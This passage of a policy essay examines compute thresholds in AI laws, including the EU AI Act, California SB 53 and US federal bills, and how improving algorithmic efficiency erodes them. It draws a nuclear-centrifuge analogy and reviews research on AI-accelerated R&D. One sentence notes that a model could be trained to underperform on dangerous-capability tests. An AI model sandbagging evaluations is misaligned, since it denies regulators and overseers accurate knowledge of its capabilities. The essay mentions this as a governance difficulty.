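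Murphy's report also illustrates the limits of controls on material. American and Israeli strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. In November 2026 Western governments were still asking what had happened to the highly enriched uranium they had made, some of it close to weapons grade. The uranium's enrichment percentage matters as much as ever, but the IAEA has not been able to check where the uranium is.

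### How much was due to efficiency

Politics and illicit supply arguably mattered as much as efficiency, and nobody could have predicted their effects from a chart of kilowatt-hours per SWU. Pakistan wanted a bomb because India had tested one, and Khan stole the centrifuge designs. The National Security Archive calls the American and allied attempt to stop Pakistan "half-hearted", because Cold War priorities came first. Iraq's programme floundered until disaffected German engineers helped it. Libya gave up its centrifuges for diplomatic rather than technical reasons. West Germany and the Netherlands were leaders in centrifuges for decades but built no nuclear weapons.

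Wood and colleagues describe another political obstacle. Many states without nuclear weapons had grown tired of giving up rights while the nuclear powers kept their arsenals, so they resisted new rules on who could own centrifuges. In Iran and Pakistan, enrichment became a source of national pride, and foreign pressure to stop it probably made it more popular.

Still, Khan's theft did so much damage partly because he stole centrifuge designs. With plans for a diffusion plant, Pakistan would have needed far more power and a much larger facility, and it is hard to imagine a black market in diffusion plants. But the importance of the theft can be exaggerated. Burr notes that experts disagree about whether Khan's supplies gave Iran a meaningful head start. According to the National Security Archive, a Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people took only 15 months in the early 1960s to get a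 group of centrifuges working together. The team had American industry and Gernot Zippe's results to draw on, but its success suggests that a capable country could develop centrifuges without stolen designs.

The most plausible reading is that the centrifuge made small, affordable plants possible, while politics and illicit supply largely determined which countries built them and when. This reading supports the claim that better enrichment technology weakened nuclear controls, but it gives electricity use a smaller role than the simple story does.

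Most of the damage to nuclear controls came from the first centrifuges that worked well enough, much as the British experts had feared in 1960. Pakistan's first centrifuges followed early Urenco designs, and Khan sold old Pakistani parts to other countries. Centrifuges' electricity use per SWU has since fallen roughly tenfold, but that long decline seems to have contributed little to the spread of the technology. Further improvements mattered more once a country was already enriching uranium under a limit on its machines, as Iran was after 2015.

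## How AI laws use training compute as a threshold

The cap of 5,060 centrifuges limited Iran's enrichment only because the parties had also frozen the type of centrifuge. Laws that count training operations let developers use any training method, and the threshold stays the same until someone with the authority changes it. How far improved methods weaken such a law depends mainly on whether the law can also cover a model on other grounds, and on who can change the threshold.

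### Why legislators chose compute

Tests of a model's abilities come too late for a rule that applies before training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, gives other reasons why such tests are hard to write into law: evaluators have no standard method, outsiders need deep access to a model to check the results, and a developer could train a model to score badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

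Compute is easier to know in advance, because developers have to set aside the chips before they start. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running for a week at its rated speed, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. A thousand of these chips would take about a year to reach 10²⁵ operations and ten years to reach 10²⁶. An auditor could make a similar calculation afterwards from the bills, since cloud companies charge by the chip-hour. The result would depend on how close to their rated speed the chips ran, which the industry has no standard way of reporting.

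Compute also correlates with capability, since more of it reliably lowers pretraining loss and models with lower loss tend to be able to do more. The link to any particular ability is much looser. According to the Institute's article, small early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way tests are scored. The link is looser still for specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, needed far less compute than a large language model.

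The remaining reason for using training compute is its cost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop. A company that can spend that much can also afford to write safety reports, and a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. This works only while compute stays expensive, because cheaper chips bring smaller developers under a law meant for large companies.

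### Filter or definition

Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as an "initial filter." A model that exceeds the threshold would come to the regulator's attention and undergo evaluation, and the results would determine which safety measures it needs. The Institute's article takes the same view.

When a compute threshold determines which models are evaluated, an evaluation can clear a harmless model above the threshold, but a dangerous model below it goes unevaluated. A law can cover that model only if it provides another way to include models, such as letting officials designate them individually. Otherwise, the law excludes any model trained with less compute than the threshold, whatever the model can do.

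Better algorithms let developers train capable models with less compute than the threshold. This weakens a law more when compute alone determines which models it covers. Calling the threshold a filter helps only if the regulator also has a way to regulate the models that the filter misses.

### The 2023 order and the EU AI Act

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set the first compute threshold to take effect. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to notify the US government, describe how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was 10²³, a thousand times lower, because even a small one might help someone make a weapon. The lower threshold was difficult to apply because outsiders can't easily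 verify how much of a model's training data was biological.

President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The 10²⁶ figure continued to appear in later American bills.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, so the gap equals some 20 months of growth. The difference still mattered at the time because the European threshold covered existing models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, while the American one was above every publicly known model.

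Crossing the European line creates a legal presumption that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Its provider must then:

- notify the European Commission
- evaluate the model
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. To do so, the Commission must first find out about the model, which would normally happen because of the model's training compute.

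### California's two tiers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A frontier developer is someone who has trained such a model or has started to. The definition includes developers who only intend to use that much compute, so the law can apply before the model exists, which would be hard to do with a test based on capability.

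Revenue then decides how heavy the duties are:

- **Every frontier developer** must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering such things as its intended uses. It must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it may not retaliate against safety staff who warn of catastrophic risks.
- **A large frontier developer**, with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It has to summarise its risk assessments publicly, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

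An early California Assembly analysis described the covered developers by compute alone, while a later one set out both tiers. The revenue test spares smaller frontier developers some paperwork and also exempts them from the law's civil penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller developers still have duties under the law, and their employees can sue over retaliation.

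A company with $100 billion in annual revenue would not be a frontier developer under SB 53 if it kept every model below 10²⁶ operations. The law defines a frontier model by training compute alone and has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate a model. The legislature seems to have known the risk of this approach, since it acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that addressing it may take further legislation.

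New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) groups these with California's as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's.

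The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Heavier requirements give developers more reason to stay below the compute threshold, and training more efficiently is a legitimate way to do so.

### What goes into the total

The European and Californian laws both count compute used beyond the main training run. The EU total includes compute for all work meant to improve a model before its release, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. California counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification.

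Heim and Koessler favor counting only pretraining compute. They argue that researchers have established the link between compute and performance for pretraining, but not for all training compute combined. Fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the total, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. Models are also fine-tuned repeatedly, often by other companies, so someone would have to keep recalculating the total.

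Their figures date from 2024. Regardless of those figures, the broad count has the advantage that developers must still count any compute they move from pretraining into reinforcement learning.

Counting the compute used after pretraining does not measure the capability it adds. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Suppose a model uses 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations in pretraining, and fine-tuning adds 1 percent to that compute but improves the model as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining compute would. The legal total is about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is still under California's threshold. Getting the same result from pretraining alone would have taken 4.75 × 10²⁶ operations, which is well over it.

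Distillation raises a similar problem. The European list would presumably include the compute a teacher model uses to write training text for a smaller model, but it does not mention the far larger amount used to train the teacher. California's definition does not mention distillation.

### Who can move the line

A compute threshold that can be revised quickly may remain useful as algorithms improve, even if the law uses no other criterion. The table shows that the rules differ widely in how quickly their thresholds can be revised.

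| Rule | Threshold, in operations | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological models | Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | European Commission |
| California SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | 10²⁶, if the compute cost over $100 million | The state's Government Operations Agency |
| Federal bill, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Congress, on a proposal from the Secretary of Energy |
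| California SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | The legislature, after yearly recommendations |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10²⁶ | A Commerce Department official, upwards only |

The European Commission has the broadest power still in force to change a compute threshold. It can raise or lower the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and the AI Act names algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. The Act leaves the timing and size of any change to the Commission.

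SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let the state's Government Operations Agency update the thresholds. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, so falling compute prices would also have raised the effective compute threshold without any change to the rules. At $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million. If the price fell to 50 cents, a model would have needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations before the law applied, and better algorithms would have made models trained with that much compute more capable.

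Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend by the start of 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Only the legislature can change the law. The department has to consider whether developers could tell in advance that a definition applies to them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders could verify it. All three criteria favour compute over capability tests.

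A fixed review date is useful. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not change its equipment list for more than a decade while its members were not meeting. The Institute's article also cites a survey which found that federal agencies review their rules more often when they have a set interval. But a fixed date can't make the legislature act on the recommendation.

The review's aim may matter more than its timing. SB 53 requires the department to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development." If the leading developers use ten times as much compute, a threshold that follows them will rise, even if better algorithms have made models below the old threshold as capable as earlier frontier models. A regulator worried about a fixed level of danger would want the threshold to fall.

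Heim and Koessler also see reason to lower a threshold as algorithms improve, and to raise it if evidence shows that models just above it are harmless or if more small developers can afford to cross it. All of these could happen at once, so knowing the rate of algorithmic progress would not be enough to decide where to set the threshold.

The 2025 federal bill gave officials the least room to change its definition. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would classify a system as advanced based only on whether it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers of advanced systems would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution.

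### The federal bills of late 2026

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed in July 2026, copies California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, including what counts towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but classifies developers by more elaborate financial criteria. Over the previous three years, a large frontier developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, these thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Large developers would need a yearly audit, and very large ones would also undergo assessments by independent, government-licensed organisations.

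The FRONTIER Act would require a Commerce Department official to review its compute threshold at least every two years, taking into account advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency." The official would have to set the threshold to cover models that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that don't, but could only increase it. If better algorithms made models trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations dangerous, the official would need to lower the threshold to meet the bill's criterion, but would have no power to do so. This restriction appears deliberate, because *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) also describes the power as one to increase thresholds.

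The bill's revenue and spending tests already spare small companies the heaviest duties, so protecting them as compute gets cheaper hardly requires a threshold that can only rise, though that may have been the sponsors' reason for it. Even an increase could come two and a half years after the need for it arose, not counting the time for public comment, because reviews happen every two years and a change must wait at least 180 days after publication.

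Representative Lori Trahan, a cosponsor of the July bill, has since revised it, and by early December there were two rival bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The article does not address how each bill determines which models it covers.

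Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a model outside its definition would presumably need no approval. A mistake in the threshold would therefore have worse consequences than under a law that only requires reports.

The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and are still taking comments on the text. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), refers to frontier models without giving a compute figure. Jacobs describes the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes." It may need to adapt because most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment, as Hashim and colleagues point out. Any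 compute figure written into the law would be a year and a half old when developers first had to comply.

The draft SAFE AI Act would also let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to their development. None of the laws already in force attempts this. Compute is the obvious input to limit, but a cap on it would stop slowing a company's progress if its researchers found ways to get more from each operation. A limit on capabilities would avoid that weakness, but it would require someone to measure them.

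## How algorithmic efficiency is measured and how fast it improves

Researchers measure progress in training methods in two main ways. They can fix a capability, such as a certain test score, and track how much compute developers need to reach it each year, or they can fix the compute and track how capable the resulting models become. The 97.7 percent fall in compute for image recognition was measured by fixing the capability, and is equivalent to a 44-fold reduction over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. A regulator could use the fall in compute to judge how far below a legal threshold a given ability may appear, and the rise in capability to judge what models just under the threshold can do.

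### A worked example

Suppose a developer in 2024 needs 8 × 10²² FLOP to train a model that reaches a certain score, and by 2026 a better method reaches it with 2 × 10²². The compute-equivalent gain is a factor of 4 over two years, or 2 per year, compounded. If the developer still uses 8 × 10²² FLOP with the better method, the new model should do about as well as the old method would have done with 3.2 × 10²³, provided the gain is also a factor of 4 in larger training runs.

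The efficiency gain from a new training method may vary with the amount of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C). Training with the new method on C/f(C) operations matches training with the old one on C. For example, if f is 4 when C is 8 × 10²², the new method needs 2 × 10²² operations to match the old one. Finding f at 3.2 × 10²³ would require an experiment at that scale.

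Efficiency gains compound, so small disagreements about the yearly rate soon become large. Published rates range from about 3 to about 60 times a year. After two years at those rates, a given capability would take between roughly 1/9 and 1/3,600 of the original compute.

### Three times a year, the historical baseline

The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It uses data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pretraining. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3. Over the whole period, training became some 22,000 times more efficient.

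In the historical data, newer models were also bigger, so it is hard to tell how much of their improvement came from better methods and how much from more compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite one critic, Whitfill, who argues that correcting for this might cut the estimated progress by a factor of about ten. The annual rate would fall much less, since a 22,000-fold gain over ten years is 2.7-fold a year and a 2,200-fold gain is 2.2-fold a year.

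Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, quotes a 2025 guess of about 4 times a year from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. It also quotes an estimate of about 3 times a year, based on falling prices for open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, although prices reflect the cost of running a model more than the cost of training it.

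### Putting many tests on one scale

Few tests stay useful for long. A new one is too hard for every model, and a few years later, or sometimes a few months, the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by joining 38 tests into a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

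where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. Since many models took overlapping sets of tests, the fit can place two models on the scale even if they never took the same one. GPT-4, from March 2023, comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

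A further equation separates compute from methods:

C = k ln F + b,

where F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Each generation came in several sizes that shared the same training recipe, so the differences within it should be due to compute. The average k was 0.168. They then found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models of their day.

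Both standard measurements follow from those two numbers. At fixed compute, capability rises by about 0.3 units a year, slightly more than a quarter of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At fixed capability, the compute needed falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The estimated yearly rise in capability is much more certain than the sixfold yearly fall in compute. Ho and colleagues put the rise in capability between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year, but their range for the fall in compute runs from a factor of 1 (no progress) to a factor of 50. Any error in k changes the exponent used to calculate the fall in compute. The central estimate is a 4-fold yearly fall with the k of LLaMA 2 and a 20-fold fall with that of LLaMA 3.1. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. They also assume that k never changes, which means that better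 methods help equally at every scale.

These estimates pass a rough check. The most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year in total, which leaves about 0.25 for growth in compute. With k at 0.168, a gain of 0.25 requires compute to grow 4.5-fold each year, close to the 4.1-fold yearly growth for notable models that Gundlach and colleagues cite from Sevilla and Roldán (2024).

### From 3 to 60 times a year

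The highest published estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The paper puts catch-up progress at a factor of 16 to 60 per year, based on models from 2023 to 2025. Progress is "catch-up" when someone had already reached the same capability with more compute. The paper estimates the rate by drawing a line through the models that set efficiency records at each date.

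Much of the gap between 3 and 60 comes from which models one counts. Ho and colleagues got 6 times a year from the most capable models, but 9 times, with a range of 3 to 40, when they followed the models with the best algorithms instead. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, offer a starker case. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. One can get at least three rates out of their data:

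- Progress shared by the whole field cut the compute for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last of three periods. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so this is roughly 3.5 times a year.
- The least compute with which any major developer reached a score of 15 percent, after a correction for guessing, fell 50-fold. If that took the full 26 months from January 2023, it is about 6 times a year.
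- Counting small developers as well, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, which over the same 26 months is about 60 times a year. Mertens and colleagues mention this last figure without showing the analysis.

A model that sets an efficiency record is by definition an outlier. Its developer may have better methods, but the model may also have been trained for that particular test or on a stronger model's outputs. Test questions also leak into training data over time, which inflates later models' scores. An average over hundreds of models is much less affected by these problems, but it is a poor guide to what the most efficient developer can do.

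The estimates also differ in which training they cover. The 2024 baseline covers only pretraining, while MIRI's estimate includes what developers do afterwards, such as training a model to reason at length before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues, citing an estimate by Ho and Berg, equate reasoning training with about ten times more pretraining compute. Spread over two years, a single tenfold gain multiplies efficiency by about 3.2 a year. Combined with the historical factor of 3 a year, that gives nearly 10 a year without any change in the pace of pretraining research. However, reasoning models use more compute each time they run because their answers are longer, so part of the gain arguably shifts compute from training to use rather than saving it.

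Estimates of progress also depend on whether they include distilled models. Ho and colleagues removed these models from their data, and an estimate that keeps them will be higher. Someone who only wants to know how little compute a newcomer needs might reasonably keep them, provided the newcomer has access to a teacher model.

| Source | What it covers | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× |
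| Mertens and colleagues | Average of 809 models, 2022–2025 | 3.5× (derived from 7.5× in total) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Most capable models | 6× (1–50×) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Models with the best algorithms | 9× (3–40×) |
| MIRI | Most efficient models, all training, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |

Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and the 2025 papers, reviewed the evidence in a February 2026 Epoch AI essay on the least understood driver of AI progress. Ho concluded that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, and possibly by ten or more, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could move some estimates by close to a factor of ten. That seems about right. For frontier capabilities, a 3- to 10-fold fall each year fits most of the evidence. A higher figure is plausible for a developer catching up to a known capability, but nobody has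 shown how much of it would remain without teacher models and training aimed at the tests.

### Differences between developers

Mertens and colleagues mainly asked whether leading companies have a "secret sauce", meaning methods that get more from the same compute than others can. They fitted a regression that explains each model's score by its compute, release period and developer, and treated the unexplained part of the score as specific to the model.

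Some developers do seem to train models more efficiently than others. Small developers, often non-profit groups, needed 60.5 times as much compute as Microsoft to reach a given score (the paper rounds this to 61). DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for efficient training, was only 2.3 times as efficient as the small developers. Microsoft's advantage over DeepSeek was therefore smaller, a factor of about 26.

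These numbers may overstate some developers' efficiency, because Mertens and colleagues calculate compute from a model's size and the amount of text it trained on. The formula leaves out any compute spent on a teacher model, so a developer that trains small models on text from a large one would look extremely efficient. They list teacher models and high-quality data among the possible sources of a developer's efficiency advantage.

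Models from the same company also vary in how efficiently they use compute. After controlling for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times more efficient than one at the 10th. On a test of difficult mathematics, the difference was 186-fold, perhaps because some developers had focused on mathematics. A regulator who knew who trained a model, when, and with how much compute could still only roughly estimate how capable it is.

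At the frontier, though, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to scale. The training compute of the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, far more than any other factor. The developers' special methods mattered most in smaller models that reproduced what larger ones could already do.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablation experiments to find which inventions could account for a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency. They took a small modern language model, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most changes were worth less than a factor of 2. Multiplied together, the separate gains would come to a factor of 21.7, but the improvements overlapped, so the actual total was 7.9. These totals compare the modern model with an LSTM, an older type of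 network that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, began to displace in 2017.

That total covers only the tested changes. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and models that use only part of their network at a time raises it to about 76, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

Training the models at a range of sizes revealed most of the missing gains. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold efficiency gain from switching to an early transformer.

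The other gain that depended on scale came from changing how developers split compute between model size and training text. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. The rule that Kaplan and colleagues proposed in 2020 favoured larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained the model Chinchilla, found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The old rule wasted little compute in small training runs, but the waste grew with scale, and by 2023 the correction improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7.

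Everything else in the reconstruction contributes only a factor of 2.6. Together, the three factors give an efficiency gain of about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of that gain, measured logarithmically because the factors multiply. Gundlach and colleagues do not settle what explains the remaining 6.5-fold gap to the 2024 baseline. It could be due to better data, many small improvements, or errors in their extrapolation.

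*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolates a long way from small models. Its largest transformer had 29 million weights, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. A conference abstract of the paper put the total efficiency gain at 6,930-fold, and a later version revised it to 3,360-fold. The result depends heavily on how well one believes an LSTM could have scaled. The claim that a few changes account for most of the gain seems more reliable than either total, since both versions put the share near 90 percent.

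Sanderson and colleagues (2025) had made a similar distinction between compute-dependent advances, which help mainly in large training runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at any size. They experimented with nanoGPT, a small open-source program for training models like GPT-2. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Sanderson's team found modest gains, of around 1.7 times, from components such as a better way of encoding word order. The team estimated that switching from LSTMs to transformers gave a gain of 20 to 50 times for training runs of about 10¹⁹ FLOP, and suggested that the gain might depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues then tested this directly.

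The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline method and the amount of compute used in the comparison. If a series of modern models all use the same method but each is larger than the last, their efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute increases, but does not grow at all relative to an ordinary transformer. A yearly rate therefore means little unless its source also gives the baseline and the amount of compute.

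Developers with more compute also benefit more from algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is tiny by today's standards, algorithms became perhaps 20 times more efficient in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give in hardware. Developers with large compute budgets saw efficiency improve by a factor of thousands. If that pattern continues, a limit on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, because large-scale gains would be out of reach and researchers could not discover them in small experiments. Gundlach's later essay, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates that efficiency improves by a factor of only about 1.6 a year when data and model size stay the same.

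This seems to contradict Mertens and colleagues, who found that better methods mattered most in small models, but "small" refers to very different sizes in the two studies. The efficient models in Mertens and colleagues' data were trained with around 10²¹ FLOP, some hundred thousand times more than the 10¹⁶ in Gundlach and colleagues' smallest comparison. They also had better data, later training stages and possibly teacher models, none of which Gundlach and colleagues tested. Both findings can be true. A decade of better algorithms has helped well-funded companies some way behind the frontier a lot, but has done little for a hobbyist with one chip.

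### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

All of these rates describe past progress, mostly from research done by people. AI models now write much of the code at the leading developers. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, merged code representing very high effort on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer in *When AI builds itself*, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. More code does not necessarily mean faster progress, since researchers also have to wait for experiments to run.

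The best evidence on progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees, studied internal data on test scores, compute and headcount, and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

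METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR measured this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as the Rosetta Stone paper. Scores on the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said this last drop might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

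Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and not a lasting change of pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Progress was already fast during the comparison period. Ho and colleagues found that the pace of progress at the frontier nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, probably helped by the arrival of reasoning models later that year. Anthropic's doubling would be in addition to that increase. However, their method also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none, so Ho and colleagues recommend using it as a prompt for further investigation.

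Capability can also rise faster because a company spends more on training. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. If so, algorithmic progress must have accelerated more than capability did overall. In the industry-wide figures of Ho and colleagues, algorithms accounted for a little over half of the yearly rise in capability. With that split, and with compute contributing at its old pace, algorithms would have to improve more than two and a half times as fast for capability to rise 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic's split may be different, and the published evidence does not settle it.

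Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on missing material. But it also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

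The acceleration is more certain than AI's share of it. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent to AI, with other causes more important in late 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks the share is below half, because METR's figure does not allow for growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli borrows a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes the work AI does. In this model, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.46, and doubling experimental compute as well raises the factor to 2. Tadepalli also expects a company to buy more compute for experiments when AI makes its researchers more productive, which brings the two accounts closer. Whether to credit that compute to AI is partly an accounting choice, but a company that could not get the extra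 chips would see a much smaller speed-up.

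## How efficiency gains weaken a fixed compute threshold

If better methods cut the compute needed for a capability by a factor of g each year, a capability that took T operations at the start takes T/gᵗ after t years. A threshold that legislators set at T to mark that capability is then too high by a factor of gᵗ.

The same relation shows how long a threshold lasts. The compute needed falls from T to a lower amount L in

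t = ln(T/L) / ln g

years. For a tenfold fall, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, the top of the fraction is ln 10, or 2.303. If g is 3, the fall takes 2.303/1.099, or about 2.1 years. If g is 60, it takes 2.303/4.094, or about 0.6 years.

The table tracks a capability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP when legislators chose that threshold, assuming three of the rates of efficiency gain that researchers have published or suggested.

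| Years later | FLOP needed, g = 3 | FLOP needed, g = 10 | FLOP needed, g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

President Biden's order introduced the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in October 2023, so the bottom row roughly describes the situation today. Even at the slowest rate, a capability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP then would now need less than the European threshold of 10²⁵.

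The fastest rate is hard to believe over that long a period. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If efficiency improved 60 times a year, a developer could match it three and three-quarter years later with about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single A100 chip at its rated speed could perform in under four hours. At 3 times a year, the developer would need about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-3, which is much more plausible. The higher rate may still be right for catch-up progress over a couple of years.

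### What the formula assumes

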